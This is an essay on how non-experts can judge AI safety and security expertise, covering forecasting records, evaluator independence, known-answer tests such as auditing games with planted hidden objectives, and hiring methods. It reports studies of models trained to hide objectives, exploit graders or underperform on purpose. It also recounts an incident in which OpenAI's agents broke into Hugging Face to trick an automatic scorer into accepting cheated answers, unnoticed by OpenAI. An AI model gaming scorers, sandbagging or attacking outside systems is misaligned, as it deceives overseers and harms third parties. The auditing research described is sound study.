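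Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a great open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, found by its AI agents. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

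Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports better results for forecasters. In an earlier survey, the median forecast for AI's score on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The survey's forecast for Cybench, a test of computer security skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasting AI a year ahead was therefore feasible for at least some groups and some questions.

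Superforecasters' general track record was a poor guide to their accuracy in this new field. That is surprising, because CXO Advisory, an investment research site, reports that Tetlock's better forecasters also did well on questions outside their own fields. One possible explanation is that Tetlock's experts tended to expect too much change. People who learn to expect less change will forecast ordinary political questions better, but that habit would have made their forecasts about AI in 2025 and 2026 worse.

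Todd's evidence is too thin to establish that company leaders are the best judges of AI, because nearly all of his questions depend on how fast AI improves, which makes his 18 months closer to one observation than to dozens. A chief executive who always tells investors that a breakthrough is near will look wise in any period of fast progress. Leaders also see their own models before anyone else does. Predicting how capable AI will be is also a different skill from knowing how to make it safe.

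A single bold success deserves even less weight. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. But Larrick and Feiler cite a study by Denrell and Fang, which found that economists whose extreme predictions had come true did much worse afterwards, probably because they had been right by luck the first time.

A claimant's good forecasting score may also reflect the ability of their software rather than their own. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, though nobody yet knows how they will do on unusual ones. In a tournament described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce.

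A buyer would learn more from predictions about a claimant's own work. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a format that a layman can follow. In each of five areas, from video games to mathematics, the author gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one, then scored all ten predictions in August. The philanthropist could ask each team for similar pairs of predictions about its next experiments. A few pairs would prove little, because luck could explain the results, but she would still learn something if a team could not name any result it expected.

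### Clean records

All three of the chief executive's finalists report that nobody broke in while they were in charge. The value of such a record depends on how many chances there were to fail. Suppose a system has withstood 30 independent attacks. If each attack had a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that all 30 would fail is 0.9^30, or about 4%. That is unlikely but possible, so the attacks' true success rate could still be about 10%.

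Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the *rule of three*:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of independent trials without a failure

"Plausible" here means that a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. After 30 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%, and after 300 it is about 1%. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 clean trials. If the company would notice only half of all successful attacks, every limit doubles.

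A finalist's track record may be most naturally counted in years. Suppose a good head of security suffers a known breach in 2% of years and a poor one in 10%. The good one has a 90% chance of going five years without a known breach, and the poor one has a 59% chance. Five clean years are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely for a good head of security as for a poor one.

The rule also assumes the trials are independent, and in alignment they often are not. If one researcher writes 30 similar tests and the model can recognise her style, it may behave well in all 30 for the same reason. The 30 passes may then provide little more evidence than one would.

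### Flaws on the public record

Security testers can point to flaws they have found, which is better evidence than an absence of failures. A tester who finds a flaw in widely used software normally reports it privately to the software's maker. Once the company has fixed the flaw, it usually publishes a notice, often crediting the finder, and the flaw receives a number in CVE, a public catalogue. Companies have little reason to invent embarrassing flaws in their own products, so a notice crediting the tester is good evidence that the tester found a real one.

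The chief executive can ask a testing firm for the three most serious flaws its current staff have found, then read the notices. He should judge the flaws by severity rather than number, because a tester can collect dozens of trivial ones. AI models now find flaws too, so he should also ask what the tester contributed. An empty public record is much weaker evidence, since many good testers work under contracts that forbid them to publish.

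Alignment researchers can build a similar record by showing that a released model misbehaves in a way its developer missed. If the developer confirms the fault and changes the model, a layman can give weight to that confirmation because the developer would have preferred not to admit the fault.

### Endorsements in a divided field

Alignment researchers disagree in public about which research is worth doing. One example is *interpretability*, the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour and the field in which the philanthropist's detector team works. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for far more of it and hoped that by 2027 it could reliably detect most problems in a model. A month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported that one of the field's most popular techniques did worse than a simpler method at spotting harmful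 requests, and the team cut back its work on that technique. In May Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that years of work on the dominant approach had produced very little.

All of these people know the subject far better than the philanthropist does, so she can't settle the matter by finding someone with better credentials. She may learn from an endorsement only which side the endorser is on. Someone who believes in interpretability may praise most teams that do it, including weak ones. She could instead ask a sceptic which interpretability teams do careful work. If the sceptic names her detector team, that is better evidence that the team is competent, though the whole approach may still fail.

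The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter about "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside AI companies as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. The Forum said companies should use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026) replied on 28 November, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, that many of the Forum's own members did not look independent.

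Bak-Coleman traced money and staff between AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism, and the evaluators. He argued that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that in turn fund the evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley had previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Bak-Coleman asked how people would feel if investors in oil companies had paid for the groups that inspected those companies. He acknowledged that a few members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, were exceptions.

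The evaluators have a case too. The letter treats independence as a requirement, and METR, one of the best-known members, asks staff in its written conflict-of-interest policy to record any conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read about it would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman expected defenders to say that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees have sold theirs. He answered that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions, and that the public has to be able to trust it.

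Many people learn to test the most advanced models by working at AI companies, so a rule that excluded everyone with ties to those companies might exclude many of the most competent people. Funders and lab leaders also can't tell from a person's ties which way any bias would run, because a donor with AI shares may prefer reassuring results and a donor who fears a catastrophe may prefer alarming ones.

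Bak-Coleman's evidence shows that the ties exist, but it doesn't identify an evaluation that they distorted. The ties still matter to a buyer who wants a second opinion, because two evaluators with the same funders and former colleagues may share blind spots. The buyer could choose a second evaluator without these ties to the first, or ask each evaluator for a published report in which it criticised an organisation that shares one of its funders. An evaluator that has published such a report has shown some willingness to risk its income.

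The philanthropist would create the same kind of tie, since her fortune came from shares in an AI company. If she paid a team the whole $2 million at the start, it could publish findings that embarrassed her old employer without fear of losing the money. But she would have nothing left to withhold if the work was careless.

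## Tests whose answers the buyer already holds

A buyer can check safety work without following the technical reasoning by using a *known-answer test*, in which she holds the answer because someone planted it or because she can measure the outcome. For example, to test a team's lie detector, an outsider could secretly train some models to lie and give the buyer a sealed list of them. The buyer then only has to compare the list with the team's report.

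### Actors with scripted illnesses

Researchers have used such tests on a large scale in medicine, where they often can't tell from records whether a doctor was right. *Simulated patients and their reality* explains that if a doctor never diagnosed a patient correctly, researchers cannot compare the treatment the patient got with the treatment he needed. In India, the records were also often missing.

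The remedy is the *standardised patient*, a local person trained to present the same case to many doctors without the doctors knowing (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019, *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*). *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) points out that the researchers choose the illness, so they can write the marking scheme before the first visit. They can also compare doctors fairly, because all of them see the same case.

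*Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2018) reports on 24 actors who made about 2,600 visits to private clinics in Mumbai and Patna. In the simplest of four scripts, the actor complained of a fever and a cough that would not go away. Doctors passed if they ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or referred the patient to someone suitable. Unnecessary drugs did not count against them. Even with this lenient marking, a patient who picked a clinic at random would have received correct care about 35% of the time.

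Medical degrees did predict performance. Doctors with at least a standard medical degree gave correct care in 54% of visits, while everyone else, from homeopaths to people with no training, did so in 19%. After adjustment for city, script and how clinics were sampled, qualified doctors had 2.8 times the odds of giving correct care. But qualification and city together explained less than half of the variation in correct care, and both groups included very good and very bad practitioners.

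Kwan and colleagues looked for a common, defensible approach that the marking scheme might have wrongly failed among the 834 visits in which doctors mishandled the simplest case, and did not find one. In a polluted city, for example, it could be sensible to treat the cough and ask the patient to come back in a few days. The doctors gave antibiotics, steroids and cough syrup in many different combinations, which looks more like guesswork than a shared approach.

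In another 109 visits in Patna, practitioners saw a second actor with the same script as the first. They repeated about 75% of what they had done before, including their mistakes. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, but it suggests that even a single test gives some evidence of how a person will handle the next case.

A degree can be a much weaker sign of knowledge when colleges set their own standards. In *Two Indias*, Das, Daniels and colleagues (2022) tested the medical knowledge of practitioners from 1,519 villages. Practitioners in Tamil Nadu with no formal training knew more on average than fully trained doctors in Bihar. Indian medical colleges wrote their own final exams, and no national exam held them to a common standard. Training can help people who lack a degree, but perhaps only with part of the job. *Treatment by untrained providers among sick infants in rural Odisha,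 India* cites a randomised trial in which training helped practitioners without formal qualifications manage more cases correctly but did not reduce their unnecessary use of antibiotics.

### What doctors knew and what they did

In Delhi and China, researchers returned to the same practitioners a few weeks after the actors' visits and asked how they would treat a hypothetical patient with the same symptoms. Daniels and colleagues report that the share who recommended an X-ray or sputum test was higher for the hypothetical patient than for the actors, by 62 percentage points in Delhi and 47 in China. Many practitioners therefore knew the right answer but did not act on it. They also prescribed more unnecessary drugs to the actors than they said they would.

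Effort may be part of the explanation. *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery* (Das, Holla and colleagues, 2016) compared doctors in rural India who worked in both a public clinic and their own private practice. They did better on every measure in their private clinics, although their knowledge was presumably the same in both.

An interview about a hypothetical break-in is like the second visit, so the chief executive should expect it to make his finalists look better than they are. He cannot send an actor to the finalists before he hires one of them, but unannounced break-in tests during probation would show what the new head of security does in practice.

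### Faults hidden in AI models

Alignment researchers call their version an *auditing game*. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues from Anthropic and other organisations ran the best-known one, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model with the hidden objective of earning high scores from the software that graded its answers in training, even by exploiting that software's flaws. Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could study its internal numbers and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it, as a customer would.

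The three teams with full access found the objective, and the fourth did not. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions another game from 2025, in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Conversation alone was not enough there either. A buyer who sets such a test therefore has to give every claimant the same access, or she may measure access instead of skill. She also shouldn't read much into the failure of a team that could only talk to the model.

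A game with four teams and one fault is far too small to show how much skilled auditors differ from weak ones. Games with human players are also hard to repeat, because anyone who looks for the same fault a second time already knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this by replacing the human auditors with an AI investigator, which starts afresh each time. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only praise to people who seemed to work at Anthropic. The investigator, a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses each time. A second AI system checked whether any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write varied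 prompts.

Tools that read a model's internals, as the philanthropist's detector would, did worse than the best conversational tools. They improved results on some models but had no effect on others, or made results slightly worse. One tool meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. The models often gave false confessions, and the investigator pursued those instead of the real faults.

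The philanthropist should therefore not judge the detector by its score alone. She could have someone else examine the same models just by talking to them. If that person finds as many faults as the detector team, the detector has added nothing.

Useful evidence also did not guarantee a right answer. In one case, the investigator had a summary that plainly described the hidden behaviour, a model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but mistook it for flattery and failed. The buyer should test the team together with its tool, because the wrong team may find very little even with a good tool.

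### Flaws planted in software

Computer security has an older tradition of such tests. Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application in which the researchers knew of seven flaws, for *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013). None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

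That last result matters for scoring. If a buyer counts only the planted flaws that a tester finds, she rewards whoever sends in the longest list. AuditBench's ten guesses have the same weakness. The buyer can limit the number of reports, or include a system with no planted flaws and see who reports one. But a real system may have flaws that nobody planted, so a tester who reports something unexpected should have the chance to demonstrate it.

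DARPA, the American military's research agency, has used planted flaws to award millions of dollars in prizes. In its AI Cyber Challenge, teams built automated systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had put into widely used open-source software. In the final, in August 2025, the seven teams between them found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, which suggests that the skill carries over from planted flaws to real ones. But nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed, so nobody can calculate what share of them they found.

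### How sure three tests can make a buyer

Suppose a skilled auditor finds a planted flaw 80% of the time and a weak auditor finds it 30% of the time. Each find then has a diagnostic value of 80/30, or about 2.7, and each miss has a value of 20/70, or about 0.29. The philanthropist gives a claimant three separate tests.

| Flaws found | Skilled auditors with this result | Weak auditors with this result | Chance the claimant is skilled, if 1 in 10 are | Chance, if 1 in 2 are |
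| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 51.2% | 2.7% | 68% | 95% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 18.9% | 18% | 67% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 44.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 0 | 0.8% | 34.3% | 0.3% | 2% |

A perfect result on the three tests raises the chance that an auditor is skilled from 1 in 10 to about 2 in 3, so she would still be wrong to trust about one perfect scorer in three. If she insisted on a perfect result, she would also turn away the 49% of skilled auditors who miss at least one flaw.

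More tests help with both problems. If she sets ten tests and requires auditors to succeed on at least seven, 88% of skilled auditors pass and only about 1% of weak ones do. A claimant who passes then has a 90% chance of being skilled, even if only 1 in 10 claimants are.

The three tests also have to be independent. If anyone who finds one flaw will find all three, a perfect result raises the chance from 1 in 10 to only 23%. So the flaws should differ in kind, and preferably come from different people. The 80% and 30% are invented, but a buyer can roughly estimate the real figures by giving the same tests to a few people whose skill she has other reasons to trust, and to a few bright outsiders.

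### Planting a fault well

The philanthropist cannot plant a fault in a model herself, so she has to find somebody who can. She again has to choose an evaluator, but the choice is easier this time because she can ask for a demonstration. If the planted fault makes a model lie about chemistry, the evaluator should be able to show her the model doing so, alongside an unaltered copy that answers truthfully.

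The buyer should check that a model shows its planted behaviour before using it as a test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports such a check on 13 AuditBench models, with pass marks fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the unaltered model did. Only 7 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all of their main models met the lower standard of showing the behaviour more often than the unaltered model.

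A test is unfair to good auditors if some of the planted faults are not actually present. If 6 in 13 were missing, a skilled auditor would find only 43% of the faults the buyer tried to plant, and a miss would have a diagnostic value of 0.68 instead of 0.29. A buyer who did not know this would treat each miss as much stronger evidence against the auditor than it was.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces that a fault arising gradually would not. The investigator's success depended heavily on how they planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, and nobody knows which group is more like a future model whose fault arose without being planted. Passing an easy test is weak evidence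 of expertise, so such a test is more useful for rejecting claimants than for choosing them.

Claimants can also practise for a particular kind of test. In 2016 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues published LAVA, a system that automatically plants flaws in software, and used it to plant more than 2,000 in four small programs. The two flaw-finding tools they tried found fewer than 2% of them. Two years later a new tool, Angora, found most of them. Some of that was real progress, but LAVA's flaws were all triggered in much the same way, by a fixed value at a certain point in the input. A tool that could find those values would therefore do far better on these programs than on ordinary software.

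AuditBench's models are public, so a claimant could have studied all 56. As with leaked exam tasks, the remedy is to use new faults in each round.

### Scoring the choice of experiments

If the buyer can measure the result, nobody has to plant anything. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* for *research taste*, which they define as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, though they tested only the last two.

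Jaffe and Sherburn keep TasteVal's eight tasks secret, but they published a task they had not used. In it, the researcher picks 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool ten times as large. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well the model predicts new text in nine languages. Anyone can see which of two scores is better, even though nobody knows the best possible selection.

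The person or AI system under test never writes code. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI system, the same one for everybody, runs it on a single chip and reports back. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of the chip's time, so someone who chooses experiments badly runs out of time before reaching a good score. Jaffe and Sherburn compare two attempts by how much of this time they took:

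compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ hours the claimant needed to reach it

The multiplier is 2 if the expert needed 40 hours and the claimant needed 20. The experts were 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a range of error from 1.15 to 4.37.

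The margin is wide, even after six attempts at nearly every task, because results often differed by a factor of ten or more between tasks. A buyer who gives a claimant only one task will therefore learn very little. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, so all eight tasks would cost about $73,000 per person. That is a lot for an interview but less than 4% of a $2 million grant.

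The experts had to design their experiments without AI help. A buyer would need to enforce the same rule, since an attempt by Opus 5.5 costs only $282. If the claimant would use such a model in the job anyway, the buyer could allow it, but she would then have to run the model alone to see what he adds.

The strongest experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Even without technical knowledge, the philanthropist can ask both of her teams how much the results in their charts changed when they ran the same experiment again. A team that never did so doesn't know whether its method is better than the older ones or the difference was due to chance.

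### Research without a known answer

Unlike much alignment research, TasteVal's tasks have a clear score. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four of the tasks. The multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, but it was in the expected direction. Someone good at improving a known score may be much worse at working out what to measure.

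The ability to choose a research problem is even harder to test. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE to compare proposals for AI safety research, but it had no correct answers to score against, so it used the preferences of experienced safety researchers. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's 92 verdicts 77% of the time, but that is after selecting for agreement. Researchers' initial scores matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Doing well on TASTE would show that a claimant thinks like established researchers, which is useful to know, but they may all be wrong about which research will matter.

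Conceptual work has the same difficulty. If someone argues that a certain way of training models will fail once the models become much more capable than people, no one yet has an answer to check the argument against. A buyer who funds only what she can test this way will fund no conceptual work. She may do better to set aside some money for it and judge it by other means.

The philanthropist's second team can be only partly tested this way. Nobody can set up a test with a known answer to whether its training method will work on future models. But an outsider could build a small model with an incentive to deceive its users, let the team retrain it, and measure how often it deceives them before and after, on questions the team has not seen. If the rate does not fall, she has a good reason not to fund the team. If it does, the team has reduced deception caused by an incentive the outsider chose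 and understood, but a future model may have other incentives to deceive.

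## Hiring studies and the selection of safety staff at AI labs

Most employers choose staff from applications, interviews, references and short exercises, and few ask every applicant to find planted flaws. Psychologists have measured how well the common methods predict performance in ordinary jobs.

### What a correlation of 0.4 means

*Predictive validity* is the correlation between applicants' scores on a selection method and how well they later do the job. If the correlation is 0.4, applicants who score one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the mean will, on average, perform 0.4 standard deviations above the mean.

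Suppose 100 people apply for a job and an employer hires the ten with the highest scores. If the scores have a validity of 0.4, about three of those ten will be among the ten best performers in the pool. Picking ten applicants at random would yield one on average. A score in the top tenth therefore has a diagnostic value of about 3.3 for identifying the top tenth of performers.

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 selection methods. Its figures were standard in the field until *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) set out the consequences of a revision the same team had published in 2022. The last column of the table uses the revised figures to calculate how often the top scorer among three finalists would be the best of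 them, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves.

| Method | Validity in 1998 | Revised validity | Chance of picking the best of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 50% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 49% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 46% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 45% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 40% |
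| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 36% |
| Picking at random | 0 | 0 | 33% |

An employer using even the best single method picks the wrong finalist half the time, but can do better by combining methods that measure different things. Schmidt and Hunter estimated that an ability test and a structured interview together had a validity of 0.63, though that figure predates the revision and is probably too high.

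These studies mostly measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which is a serious weakness for a buyer of safety work. In the study of hospital doctors, supervisors' ratings did not predict which doctors' patients would die. The chief executive would supervise the new head of security but cannot judge security. A candidate who charms him in an interview might keep charming him for years, and a validity study would count that as a successful prediction. This problem probably affects interviews more than work samples, so he should give work samples more weight than the table suggests.

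### Why the figures fell

An employer can observe job performance only among the people it hired. If it hired the applicants with the highest test scores, the scores of its staff will be bunched together, and the test will seem to predict performance less well than it would among all applicants. Psychologists call this *range restriction* and correct for it. For example, if a test correlates at 0.30 with performance among staff, and their scores are only two-thirds as spread out as the applicants', the standard formula raises the correlation to 0.43.

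The correction is right only if the estimate of bunching is right. In many studies, researchers gave a new test to existing employees. These employees were not hired using that test, so the test had not directly narrowed the range of their scores. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier summaries had nevertheless applied large corrections to such studies, using estimates of bunching from companies that had hired on the test. In the example, the right figure might have been close to 0.30. Some other figures, including those for work samples and years of experience, fell because better data had become available.

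Paul Sackett called the revision the most important paper of his career, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged its reasons for leaving studies of existing staff uncorrected. Those staff had also been selected in some way, and if that selection measured something similar to the new test, their scores on the test would be bunched too. Another critic objected that the revised figure for ability tests doesn't account for how complex a job is.

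The dispute matters most to employers considering ability tests. It matters less to the chief executive, because structured interviews rank above unstructured ones and years of experience rank last in both sets of figures.

### Which methods an outsider can run

In a *structured interview*, every candidate gets the same questions, and the interviewers score each answer against a written scale. An unstructured interview is an ordinary conversation from which the interviewers form an overall impression.

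Someone with no knowledge of security can keep an interview structured by asking the questions in order, writing down the answers, stopping colleagues from helping candidates they like, and collecting scores before the interviewers discuss them. But a specialist has to write the questions and the scoring scale. The specialist might propose this question: "An engineer who is allowed to use the model weights has begun copying very large files at night. What do you do in the first hour?" The scale could give one point to a candidate who talks about buying monitoring software, three to one who restricts the engineer's account and preserves the logs, and five to one who also checks whether an automatic backup explains the copying and considers that a thief may have the engineer's password.

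The quality of the questions probably matters a great deal. The figure of 0.42 is an average, and Sackett and colleagues' estimates imply that about one structured interview in ten has a validity below 0.18, no better than a typical unstructured interview. An outsider who runs a structured interview with generic questions from the internet may lose most of the method's value.

| Method | What an outsider can do | What needs a specialist |
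| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | Ask, record and enforce the rules | Write the questions and the scale, and score technical answers |
| Job-knowledge test | Supervise it and mark it from a key | Write the questions and the key |
| Work sample | Supervise it and check any measurable result | Design the task and judge anything without a measurable result |
| Reference call | Choose whom to call and ask what they saw | Judge whether the work they describe was good |

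One good specialist adviser could write the questions for a dozen interviews and score anonymous transcripts without meeting the candidates. This would also keep a candidate's manner from influencing the scores.

### Applications that AI can write

Employers used to learn something about applicants from cover letters because writing a good one took effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Before AI models could write well, employers were willing to pay much more for workers whose applications closely fitted the job, but afterwards they were not. Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the market to simulate hiring if written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

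*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied a freelance platform that gave its users a tool that drafts cover letters. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer became about half as strong. Employers put more weight on a worker's past jobs on the platform, which AI cannot easily fake. The study found no change in overall matching rates or wages over six months. This is consistent with the simulation, because employers could hire the same number of people at the same pay while choosing worse ones.

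For the freelancers' employers, records of past jobs were a good substitute. *Signaling in the Age of AI* warns that the loss could be worse in markets without one. AI safety is probably such a market, because many applicants are new and much of the best-informed work happens inside companies that do not publish it. A lab should now give a polished letter almost no weight. It could replace the letter with a short piece of work the applicant has already done and the name of someone who watched them do it.

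### A take-home test that the company's own models passed

AI also weakens work samples if candidates do them at home. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic, where Hume leads a team of performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the chips that train AI models. In late 2023 he spent two weeks designing a test in which candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip and were allowed to use AI.

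More than 1,000 people took the test over about the next two years, and Anthropic hired dozens of them. One early candidate scored far above everyone else, and soon after he joined he found a way around a software fault that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university, with little on their CVs to recommend them. Hume took this as a sign that the test worked. The evidence is encouraging, but Anthropic presumably hired few people with low scores, so nobody knows how low scorers would have performed.

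By May 2025, more than half of candidates would have scored better by giving the whole task to Claude. A new model, Claude Opus 4, then outscored almost all of them. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, started a second version of the task there, and cut the time limit to two hours. Several months later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and matched the best human score within two hours.

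Some of Hume's colleagues wanted to ban AI. He disliked this, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI on the job. Others wanted to pass only candidates who clearly beat what Claude could do alone. But Claude works so fast that a candidate trying to direct it might spend the two hours catching up with what it had already done.

Hume next tried a difficult problem from his own work, but Opus 4.5 solved that too, perhaps because engineers have written about similar problems for years. He finally made puzzles that use a tiny set of instructions unlike anything in ordinary programming. Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tried, and colleagues confirmed that people could still do better than the model. Candidates' early scores matched the quality of their past work, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues beat every candidate.

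The new test resembles the job less than the old one did. Hume thought realism might be "a luxury we no longer have". Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, so even the new test's puzzles may no longer distinguish people's work from a model's.

An outsider can check whether one of these tests still works, even though only an expert could have designed it. Before the chief executive sends an exercise to anyone, he can give it to the best AI model he can buy, then have its answer marked alongside the candidates' answers without telling the marker which is the model's. If the model passes, a pass is little evidence of a candidate's own ability. He could then have candidates do the exercise in his office, or keep it as a take-home and question each candidate for half an hour about the choices in their answer.

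### How AI safety organisations choose people

Work samples are common in the field. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their users, has described a hiring process with a screening call, a take-home test of a few hours, technical interviews based on tasks from the job, and a final interview with its chief executive. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had more than 800 applicants when it looked for research analysts in 2018. It gave many of them work tests and then offered some of them paid trials that lasted months.

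A paid trial is the longest kind of work sample, and it lets a supervisor see how someone handles a problem that nobody prepared as a test. But while a new graduate may be glad of three months' pay, an experienced head of security would have to leave a good job for an uncertain one. A lab that insisted on a trial for a senior post might therefore lose the genuine experts first, as in the market for lemons.

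Fellowships do some of this screening before a lab advertises a job. The best known is MATS, which pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers for about three months. The mentors usually choose their own fellows, often with a work test, and then watch them do research. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 78% of those who replied were working on alignment. This is good evidence that MATS leads to jobs in the field, but weak evidence that alumni are good at those jobs, because fewer than half of them replied and employers may have relied on the fellowship's reputation. Nobody appears to have followed the applicants who just missed a place, so it is also unclear how much of the result comes from MATS's training and how much from its selection of fellows.

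A lab leader can learn more about a former fellow by calling their mentor than by seeing the fellowship on a CV. Schmidt and Hunter reported a validity of only 0.26 for reference checks, but a mentor can still answer factual questions, such as which part of the project the fellow did alone, what the fellow got wrong and who noticed, and whether the mentor tried to hire the fellow afterwards.

None of this helps much if the employer is looking for the wrong kind of person. MATS staff interviewed 31 people in the field for a 2024 report on hiring, and described several kinds of researcher. "Iterators" run many experiments quickly, "connectors" turn vague ideas into research plans, and "amplifiers" manage other people's work. An employer who advertises for a "strong alignment researcher" could mean any of them, and a test that finds one kind may reject another. Jobs also change faster than their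 descriptions. Hume reports that his engineers now spend much of their time on hard debugging, designing systems and checking that everything is correct, and that these skills are difficult to test objectively in a short time.

### Outside teams at OpenAI

A lab can also bring in a team instead of hiring one person. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked Redwood Research and the evaluator METR to investigate what the agents had done.

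OpenAI had not noticed the break-in at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, and on 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were responsible. If OpenAI's head of security had said on 18 July that the company had no incident to report, the statement could have been honest.

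The two teams received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. They found that the agents could already produce the answers to the security test. The attack was mainly aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. Many news stories had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. A lay reader can give the teams' finding some weight because it was specific, it contradicted those news stories, and OpenAI held the transcripts that could have refuted it.

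However, OpenAI decided what the investigators would look at. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, wrote that the agreement covered the agents' behaviour in the attack, and that nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, or whether the planned fixes would be enough. Even a competent report on the agents' behaviour therefore gives no assurance about those questions, though a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a verdict on the whole company.

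Redwood and METR took no payment, which removes one reason to please the client, though they may still want access next time. In its answers to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it had paid some private consultants who tested its o3 model, and that payment did not depend on what they found. A consultant on those terms would still be paid after reporting bad results, but might not be hired again.

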